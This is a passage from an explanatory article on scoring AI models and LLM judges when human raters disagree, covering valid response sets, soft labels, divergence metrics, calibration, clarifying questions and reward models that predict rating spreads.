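Accepting more answers makes a test easier to pass by guessing. If every item in the 100-item example is yes/no, a coin flip would score 50 percent on average against gold labels but 65 percent against valid response sets, because it gets full credit on all 30 indeterminate items. The model's rise from 71 to 86 percent therefore doesn't show a 15-point improvement in its performance. One way to correct for guessing is to divide the model's lead over the coin flip by the largest possible lead, which gives (86 − 65) / (100 − 65) = 0.60. The same calculation on the 70 determinate items alone also gives (80 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.60.

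The two figures match because a yes/no item with two correct answers can't distinguish between systems, so accepting both answers gives the same ranking as excluding the item. In the earlier comparison of Systems A and B, B led by 13 items overall because it matched more of the 150 split labels. If both answers to those 150 items are valid, A wins by 898 to 881, the same 17-item lead it has on the agreed items alone.

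On a five-point scale, accepting two ratings still leaves three wrong ones, so the item retains some value. But the set of accepted ratings can grow quickly. If an evaluator accepts 1 and 5 for the tipping reply and allows a tolerance of one point, only a 3 is wrong. A rater might then argue that 3 is fair because the advice is right in some countries and wrong in others. If the evaluator accepted that too, no rating would be wrong.

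If raters can select several options, they may do so often enough to make the test uninformative. According to the code documentation, forcing them to pick one only hides the uncertainty. That is true, but allowing several answers doesn't make the item more useful for distinguishing good judges from bad ones.

A more useful method is to have the judge give a response set too, and to penalize it for accepting too many options as well as too few. Guerdan and colleagues do this by averaging the squared differences between the judge's acceptance of each option and people's. The table shows the sum of the squared differences for each item, so lower is better.

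| Human raters | Judge accepts only yes | Judge accepts both |
|---|---|---|
| All accept only yes | 0 | 1.00 |
| Group 1: 52% only yes, 48% only no | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Group 2: 40% only yes, 60% both | 0.36 | 0.16 |

A judge that accepts everything does well on Group 2's item but badly on clear items. Under the simpler rule that any valid answer earns full credit, the same judge would never lose a point.

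The evaluator can also check whether a judge's ratings are consistent with each other. Suppose a judge gives a 5 to both "15 to 20 percent" and "Don't tip" as replies to the same tipping question. Each rating is valid for some country, but no single country fits both. The evaluator can require both ratings to be correct under the same interpretation before giving credit for the pair. This rule would pass a judge that consistently assumes the question is about Japan and fail one that approves every confident reply.

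### Conditional answers and clarifying questions

The same problem arises when the evaluator is scoring chatbots rather than judges. "15 to 20 percent" and "Don't tip" are both valid answers to the tipping question, but a chatbot that gives either one without naming a country will mislead some users. An evaluator can also require the chatbot to state the condition its answer depends on, cover the main cases or ask which one applies. This goes beyond the 2024 framework, which covers only tasks with fixed options, not open-ended replies.

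The credit each kind of reply deserves depends on the users. Suppose everyone who asks is in the United States or Japan. A user gains 1 point by getting the right advice, loses 1 by following the wrong advice, and gains nothing if they see that the advice is for another country. Reading a longer reply subtracts 0.1 points, and answering a question subtracts 0.2.

| Reply | 60% of users in the US | 98% of users in the US |
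|---|---|---|
| "15 to 20 percent." | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| "In the United States, 15 to 20 percent." | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| "In the United States, 15 to 20 percent. In Japan, don't tip." | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| "Which country are you in?" | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. When users are divided between countries, a reply that ignores the difference is much worse than one that covers both cases. When nearly all users are in one country, it's enough to name that country, because covering every case or asking wastes more time than it saves. Naming the country takes almost no time in either column, so a rule that requires chatbots to state their assumptions is easier to defend than one that requires them to ask.

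The condition also has to be right. "In Japan, 15 to 20 percent" names a country, but it should get no credit because a tip that size is bad advice there, even though the figure is valid in Chicago. "It depends on where you are" is true but doesn't help the user unless the chatbot then asks where they are.

A clarifying question is hard to score on its own because the user hasn't received any advice yet. The evaluator can reply to the question, for example with "Tokyo", and score the chatbot's next response, which can now be checked against a definite right answer. The evaluator should also tell an LLM judge that asking is acceptable, since WildBench's judge tended to mark down clarifying questions.

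If chatbots get credit for asking clarifying questions, one could earn it by asking a question every time. Pairing each item that lacks a necessary fact with one that includes it prevents this. If the user writes "I'm at a restaurant in Chicago. How much should I tip?" and the chatbot asks which country they are in, it should lose points. Together, the two items test whether the chatbot notices when a fact is missing, which neither could test alone.

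LLM judges can also give conditional answers. A judge could rate the tipping reply 5 for users in the United States and 1 for users in Japan, instead of giving it a single rating. The evaluator can compare these ratings with those from the Chicago and Tokyo panels, each of which has a clear majority. A judge that gives a 5 for both countries would get one of the two right, although its 5 would have earned full credit under the valid response set.

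## Scoring against the whole spread of ratings

The valid response set for the tipping reply contains both 5 and 1, whether one rater or nine gave it a 1. A fourth treatment keeps this difference by using a soft label, the share of raters who chose each option, as the target. For the tipping reply, the soft label is 60 percent for a 5 and 40 percent for a 1. A model is scored on how closely it predicts these shares.

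An evaluator should calculate each option's share directly from the votes. Some researchers instead use the softmax function, which raises *e* to the number of votes for each option before taking shares. This gives the majority option a share of 73 percent in a three-to-two vote and 88 percent in a six-to-four vote, although 60 percent of raters chose it both times.

### Scores for a 60/40 item

Plank lists several ways to compare a model's prediction with a soft label. Let *h* be the share of people who chose an option and *m* the share the model predicted. Three common scores, each summed over all options, are

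cross-entropy = −Σ *h* log₂ *m*

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence = Σ *h* log₂(*h* / *m*)

total variation = ½ Σ |*h* − *m*|

Cross-entropy measures how surprising the raters' choices would be, on average, to someone who relied on the model. Even a perfect prediction scores 0.97 on the tipping reply, because that is the entropy of a 60/40 split. KL divergence subtracts this entropy, so a perfect prediction scores 0. Total variation is the share of votes that would have to change for the actual shares to match the predicted ones. Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far the predicted and actual shares are from their average, and it can't exceed 1.

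| Predicted shares for 5 and 1 | Matches the majority | Cross-entropy | KL divergence | Jensen–Shannon | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | Yes | 0.97 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50/50 | Tie | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 40/60 | No | 1.09 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| 99/1 | Yes | 2.67 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| 100/0 | Yes | Infinite | Infinite | 0.24 | 0.40 |

Scoring against a gold label of 5 gives both the 60/40 and 100/0 models full credit. The other four scores all rank the 100/0 model last, below even the model that gets the majority rating wrong.

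A single infinite score makes a model's average infinite too. To avoid this, programs usually replace a predicted 0 with a tiny number, but the result then depends on that number. With one in a million, the 100/0 model's cross-entropy is 8.0, and with one in a trillion it is 15.9.

Total variation avoids this but works badly with very few raters. Suppose people split 60/40 and an evaluator asks only one person per item. A model that predicts 100/0 has an average total variation of 0.40, while one that predicts 60/40 has 0.48, so the accurate model scores worse. Cross-entropy still favors the 60/40 model on average. Even with more raters, a model that predicts the true 60/40 split will have an average total variation of about 0.12 with ten raters and 0.04 with a hundred, only because the split varies from panel to panel.

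None of the four scores accounts for how far apart ratings are on the scale. If a model predicts 60 percent 4s and 40 percent 2s for the tipping reply, its total variation is 1, the same as if it had predicted only 3s. Wasserstein distance, which Xu and colleagues mention as an alternative, measures how far the predicted ratings would have to move, on average, to match the actual ones. It is 1 point for the first prediction and 2 points for the second.

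### Why ordinary calibration fails

A model is calibrated if it is right 90 percent of the time when it is 90 percent confident, and likewise at other levels of confidence. The usual test groups predictions by confidence, compares average confidence with accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps to get the expected calibration error.

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, showed that the calibration test fails when "right" means matching the majority label. Suppose raters split 60/40 on each of 100 items and a model predicts exactly that split. Its top answer always matches the majority, so it is 100 percent accurate at 60 percent confidence and has a calibration error of 0.40. A model that wrongly predicts a 100/0 split has an error of 0.

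They confirmed this on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, which has a hundred ratings per item. The table compares the language model RoBERTa, the same model after a standard correction for overconfidence, and a predictor that outputs the share of human raters who chose each label.

| | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, corrected | Exact human shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
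| Expected calibration error | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Average total variation | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

The perfect predictor has the worst calibration error. The correction, which makes all predictions less extreme by a common factor, nearly removed RoBERTa's calibration error but brought its predictions only slightly closer to the human shares. It reduced the number of both very bad and nearly perfect predictions.

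For comparison, Baan and colleagues drew 20 of the 100 votes on each item and used them to predict all 100. Both versions of RoBERTa made far more large errors than this human sample did. The sample has a slight advantage because its votes are among the 100 it predicts, but this advantage is much too small to explain the gap.

Baan and colleagues measure the distance between the predicted and actual split of ratings on each item, then average the distances. A calibration test that counts each rater's vote as a separate case would correctly pass a model that predicts 60/40 when raters split 60/40. But it could also pass a model that predicts 60/40 for every item when raters split 90/10 on half of them and 30/70 on the rest, because the votes average 60/40 overall.

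### Training on soft labels

Developers can also train models on soft labels. *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of methods, covering 14 training methods, six datasets and six metrics. Two simple methods did best across the metrics. One trains on soft labels, and the other treats every rater's label as a separate training example.

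It makes sense that these two perform alike. With ten separate labels for the tipping reply, the total loss is six times the penalty for a label of 5 plus four times the penalty for a label of 1, which equals ten times the cross-entropy with the soft label. The methods differ mainly when some items have more raters than others, because separate labels give those items more weight.

Kurniawan and colleagues also proposed new metrics based on fuzzy set theory, in which an item can belong partly to several classes. The overlap between two sets of shares is usually the sum of the smaller share for each option. For the tipping reply and a 100/0 prediction, that is 0.6 + 0 = 0.6, or 1 minus the total variation. An F1 score built on this overlap also works when raters can choose several options and the shares add up to more than 1. They found that one version, soft micro F1, was among the best metrics,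 but training models directly on the new metrics worked less well than the two simple methods.

Soft labels can help in training even when the test has definite answers. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, had 480 people relabel images of handwritten digits, about six per image. The original labels came from the writing process, so they recorded which digit the writer had produced. On images that divided the new raters, three small neural networks trained on soft labels were 0.9, 3.9 and 3.9 points more accurate than the same networks trained on those raters' majority labels.

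The comparison with new majority labels is important because collecting more ratings also corrects some mistaken labels, and earlier studies had credited soft labels with the whole improvement. Pavlovic and colleagues consider better predictions of human uncertainty a larger benefit than the gain in accuracy. A developer can therefore have a good reason to train on the spread of ratings but no reason to score against it.

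### Asking language models to predict a split

Few datasets have enough raters for good soft labels, so a model that could predict them would save a lot of money. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested models with 8 to 671 billion parameters on yes/no judgments of chatbot replies, hate speech and emotions. For each of five datasets, they used 1,000 random items and 200 on which between a third and half of the raters were in the minority.

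Asking a model directly what share of people would say yes worked much better than asking ten times for the most likely label and counting the answers. This is not surprising, because a model that knows 60 percent of people say yes should answer "yes" all ten times.

The study also compared ordinary chat models with models trained by reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, which uses problems such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. The table shows the average gap between the predicted and actual share of yes votes on the divided items. The first three rows are averages over models of different sizes, with no examples in the prompt. ModernBERT is a much smaller model that the researchers trained on human ratings for each task.

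| | Chatbot replies | Hate speech | Positive emotion | Negative emotion | Ambiguous emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat models, answering directly | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Chat models, reasoning step by step | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Models trained on verifiable rewards | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| ModernBERT | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Ni and colleagues conclude that training on verifiable rewards significantly harms predictions on divided items. Across all settings, models with this training beat the chat models in only 18 percent of comparisons. They did worse than chat models that reason step by step on all five datasets. Compared with chat models that answer directly, they did better on four of the five datasets, but worse on four of the five when the prompt included examples. The evidence of harm is therefore strong only in comparison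 with chat models that reason step by step.

The researchers read 40 cases to find out why. In 85 percent of them, the models trained on verifiable rewards focused on the rating guidelines, as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the chat models considered people's different backgrounds. All these models date from early 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

The divided items are also an odd test because always predicting 50/50 would beat every language model average in the table. A third to a half of raters were in the minority on these items, so the error would be at most 0.17. ModernBERT may have done roughly this on chatbot replies. A three-to-two vote is only 0.1 away from an even split, and on the random items, ModernBERT's predicted variance had almost no correlation with the actual variance (0.003). Choosing items for their disagreement also tends to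 pick those whose votes landed closer to 50/50 by chance, which makes a model's predictions of a less even split look worse.

The random items are a better test of whether a model can predict which items will divide people. Without examples in the prompt, the average correlation between predicted and actual variance ranged from about 0.10 for ambiguous emotions to 0.37 for hate speech. DeBERTa, another small model trained on human ratings, reached 0.29 to 0.55 on four datasets but only 0.02 on chatbot replies. Larger language models improved more at predicting the majority label than at predicting disagreement.

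Combining many models helps only modestly. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, had 32 models each choose one label for ChaosNLI items and compared the share of models choosing each label with the share of the hundred human raters who chose it. They calculated how many randomly chosen people would match the human shares equally well. On a 60/40 item, for example, the average squared error of *n* people is 0.48/*n*. The 32 models were worth between 2.3 and 3.8 people, depending on the task. Because models tend to make the same errors, adding more of the same kind would raise this to at most about 4. Asking each model for the expected shares instead of a single label might do better.

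Models may be more useful for finding split items than for measuring the splits. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 13 models disagreed with one another mostly on the texts that divided people. An evaluator could use disagreement among models to decide which items need more human raters.

### Predicting individual raters

A model can also try to predict each rater's answer and then add up the predictions. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (Yung, Ignatev and colleagues, 2026) compared this with directly predicting the share of raters who choose each answer. About ten raters per item judged how two sentences were related, such as by cause or contrast, when no word like "because" made the relation explicit. The researchers trained models to distinguish either five broad kinds of relation or 17 narrower ones. In the table, lower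 scores are better, and total variation is half the Manhattan distance reported in the study.

| Model trained on | 5 kinds: cross-entropy | 5 kinds: total variation | 17 kinds: cross-entropy | 17 kinds: total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 1.71 | 0.29 | 3.07 | 0.56 |
| Shares of raters | 1.34 | 0.27 | 2.27 | 0.44 |
| Individual raters' labels | 1.40 | 0.18 | 2.95 | 0.59 |

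Training on the shares is clearly best with 17 kinds of relation, but with five, the best method depends on the metric. The individual model also had an advantage, because its input identified the people who had rated each test item and it averaged its predictions for them. It could not do this for a new panel.

When predicting a particular person's label, the individual model was right 84 percent of the time with five kinds of relation and 44 percent with 17. The model trained on shares, which gave the same answer for everyone, was right 46 and 29 percent of the time. The individual model learned some raters' habits well, such as a preference for relations of contrast. It did badly on two people who often chose "no relation" when unsure, because they did so inconsistently.

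### Reward models that predict a spread

When a conventional reward model gives two replies equal scores, everyone may find them equally good, or half of people may strongly prefer one and half the other. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models that can distinguish these cases.

Their first model treats the reward for a reply as a bell curve with its own mean and variance. The difference between two replies' rewards determines a rater's answer. A difference below 0.5 in either direction is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and a larger one is a significant preference. Training adjusts the curves until the predicted shares of these answers are close to the actual shares. The model flags a pair as divisive when the curves are wide compared with the distance between their means. Their second model predicts the share of ratings at each score from 1 to 5. They also used it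 to find divisive prompts in WildBench.

The table shows how often each type of model picked the reply that a rater preferred, and how well it detected pairs with significant preferences on both sides. The detection score is how often the model ranks a divided pair as more divisive than another pair, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref: preferred reply | MultiPref: detection | HelpSteer2: preferred reply | HelpSteer2: detection |
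|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score (several models) | 0.64–0.66 | 0.40–0.49 | 0.67–0.68 | 0.48–0.49 |
| Earlier mean-and-variance method | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| New mean-and-variance method | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Shares of scores from 1 to 5 | – | – | 0.66 | 0.65 |

Training the single-score models on every rater's vote instead of the majority vote didn't raise their detection of disagreement above chance. It made them less confident about MultiPref pairs in general, including pairs where raters agreed. The new models gained some ability to detect disagreement, with little or no loss of accuracy in picking the preferred reply.

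Suppose 150 of 1,000 pairs are strongly divided, as in HelpSteer2, and a model has a detection score of 0.65. Assume also that its scores for divided and other pairs follow bell curves of equal width. A cut-off that wrongly flags 10 percent of the other pairs would flag 85 of them and only about 34 of the divided ones. These flags could help a developer choose pairs for extra ratings, but they can't replace those ratings.

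### What the target contains

A model with a perfect score on any of these measures has predicted how one panel voted. Those votes reflect the panel's mistakes and assumptions, and another panel might vote differently, as the Chicago and Tokyo ratings showed. Li and colleagues therefore describe the human shares as an empirical target, not an error-free one.

Yung and colleagues examined 300 labels, from three raters on each of 100 items, to see what such a target contains.

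| Judgment of the label | Share |
|---|---|
| Matched at least one other rater's label | 35% |
| Differed because the text was ambiguous | 31% |
| Differed because the text was hard to interpret | 15% |
| Differed because of an error | 11% |
| Differed because of the task's design | 8% |

Nearly a fifth of the labels were errors or resulted from the task's design, as when a rater avoided the right answer because its connecting phrase sounded awkward. Some of the ambiguity arose because raters saw only a sentence or two of the surrounding text. The researchers judged the causes themselves, so the shares are approximate. A soft label would count all of these votes as equally informative.

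Careless errors distort the target most on clear items. If raters pick the wrong answer by mistake 8 percent of the time on a yes/no question, a true 60/40 split becomes about 58/42, while an item on which everyone agrees becomes 92/8. A model that correctly predicts 100/0 for the clear item then has an infinite cross-entropy, and one that predicts 92/8 gets the best possible score.

Mistakes that raters share are a worse problem for this scoring method, because they can make a correct judge score worse than one that reproduces the error. The panel split seven to three in favor of the incorrect leap-year reply. An LLM judge that correctly rejects the reply has a total variation distance of 0.70 from the panel's ratings, while one that predicts the split has a distance of 0.

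A missing fact also distorts the target. In the re-rating example, suppose a model perfectly predicted the ratings the tipping reply received when no country was given. Its predictions would have a total variation distance of 0.40 from the Chicago panel's ratings and 0.60 from the Tokyo panel's. They would be wrong for both users whose needs the rating is supposed to reflect.

Matching the spread can also lead to worse decisions. Suppose 60 percent of users are in the United States and 40 percent are in Japan. When asked about tipping, a chatbot answers "15 to 20 percent" in 60 percent of cases and "Don't tip" in the rest. The proportions of its answers match the proportions of its users exactly, but only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 percent of users get the right answer. Always giving the first answer would help 60 percent, and an answer covering both countries would help everyone.

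*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) makes a related objection, that soft metrics measure how closely a model matches human votes rather than how good its decisions are. It proposes penalizing an error less when raters disagree more, which resembles weighting by the margin of the vote. By that measure, the 60/40 and 100/0 models do equally well on the tipping reply, because both would choose a 5. This is sensible if only the chosen label matters. But if a forum sends uncertain cases to a human moderator, the probabilities matter too, and a forum using the 100/0 model would never send this one.

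### When the spread is the right target

The spread is the right target when the question is about people's reactions. A publisher who wants to know how many readers will find a joke offensive needs an estimate such as 40 percent, which the majority label "not offensive" leaves out. Likewise, if half of people prefer a short reply and half a long one, a model that predicts this split has learned something true about users, and a developer could offer both lengths.

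Scoring against the whole spread of ratings still requires raters who resemble the people whose reactions matter. Xu and colleagues recommend survey methods such as recruiting by quota and reweighting the results. If 30 percent of younger raters and 70 percent of older ones find a joke offensive, a panel that is 80 percent young will report 38 percent. If the intended audience is split equally between the two groups, reweighting changes the figure to 50 percent.

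When values are contested, the spread of ratings shows how people divide but not what a system should do. Xu and colleagues compare this situation to that of a court, which must issue one ruling but also publishes dissenting opinions. A safety judge could likewise give one decision, along with the split it predicts and the reasons on each side. The evaluator could score the predicted split against the panel's ratings and assess the decision separately.

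The shares also don't show what each side has at stake. Xu and colleagues suggest measuring minority regret, which is how much worse off a minority is than it would be with a model designed for it. In the college admissions example, a chatbot that follows the majority would give low-income students 8 fewer points of benefit than one designed for them.

The spread of ratings is the wrong target when the question has a definite answer or when the user could supply a fact missing from the item. Once the item includes that fact, any remaining disagreement, such as over the reply's length, can be scored as a spread.

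Some items need both a correct answer and a spread of ratings as targets. If a chatbot gives a charming but false explanation of leap years, an evaluator can score a judge's verdict on accuracy against the calendar rule, and the judge's prediction of the reply's appeal against the spread of ratings. A single question about overall quality would mix accuracy with appeal, and the resulting soft label would be a poor target for either.
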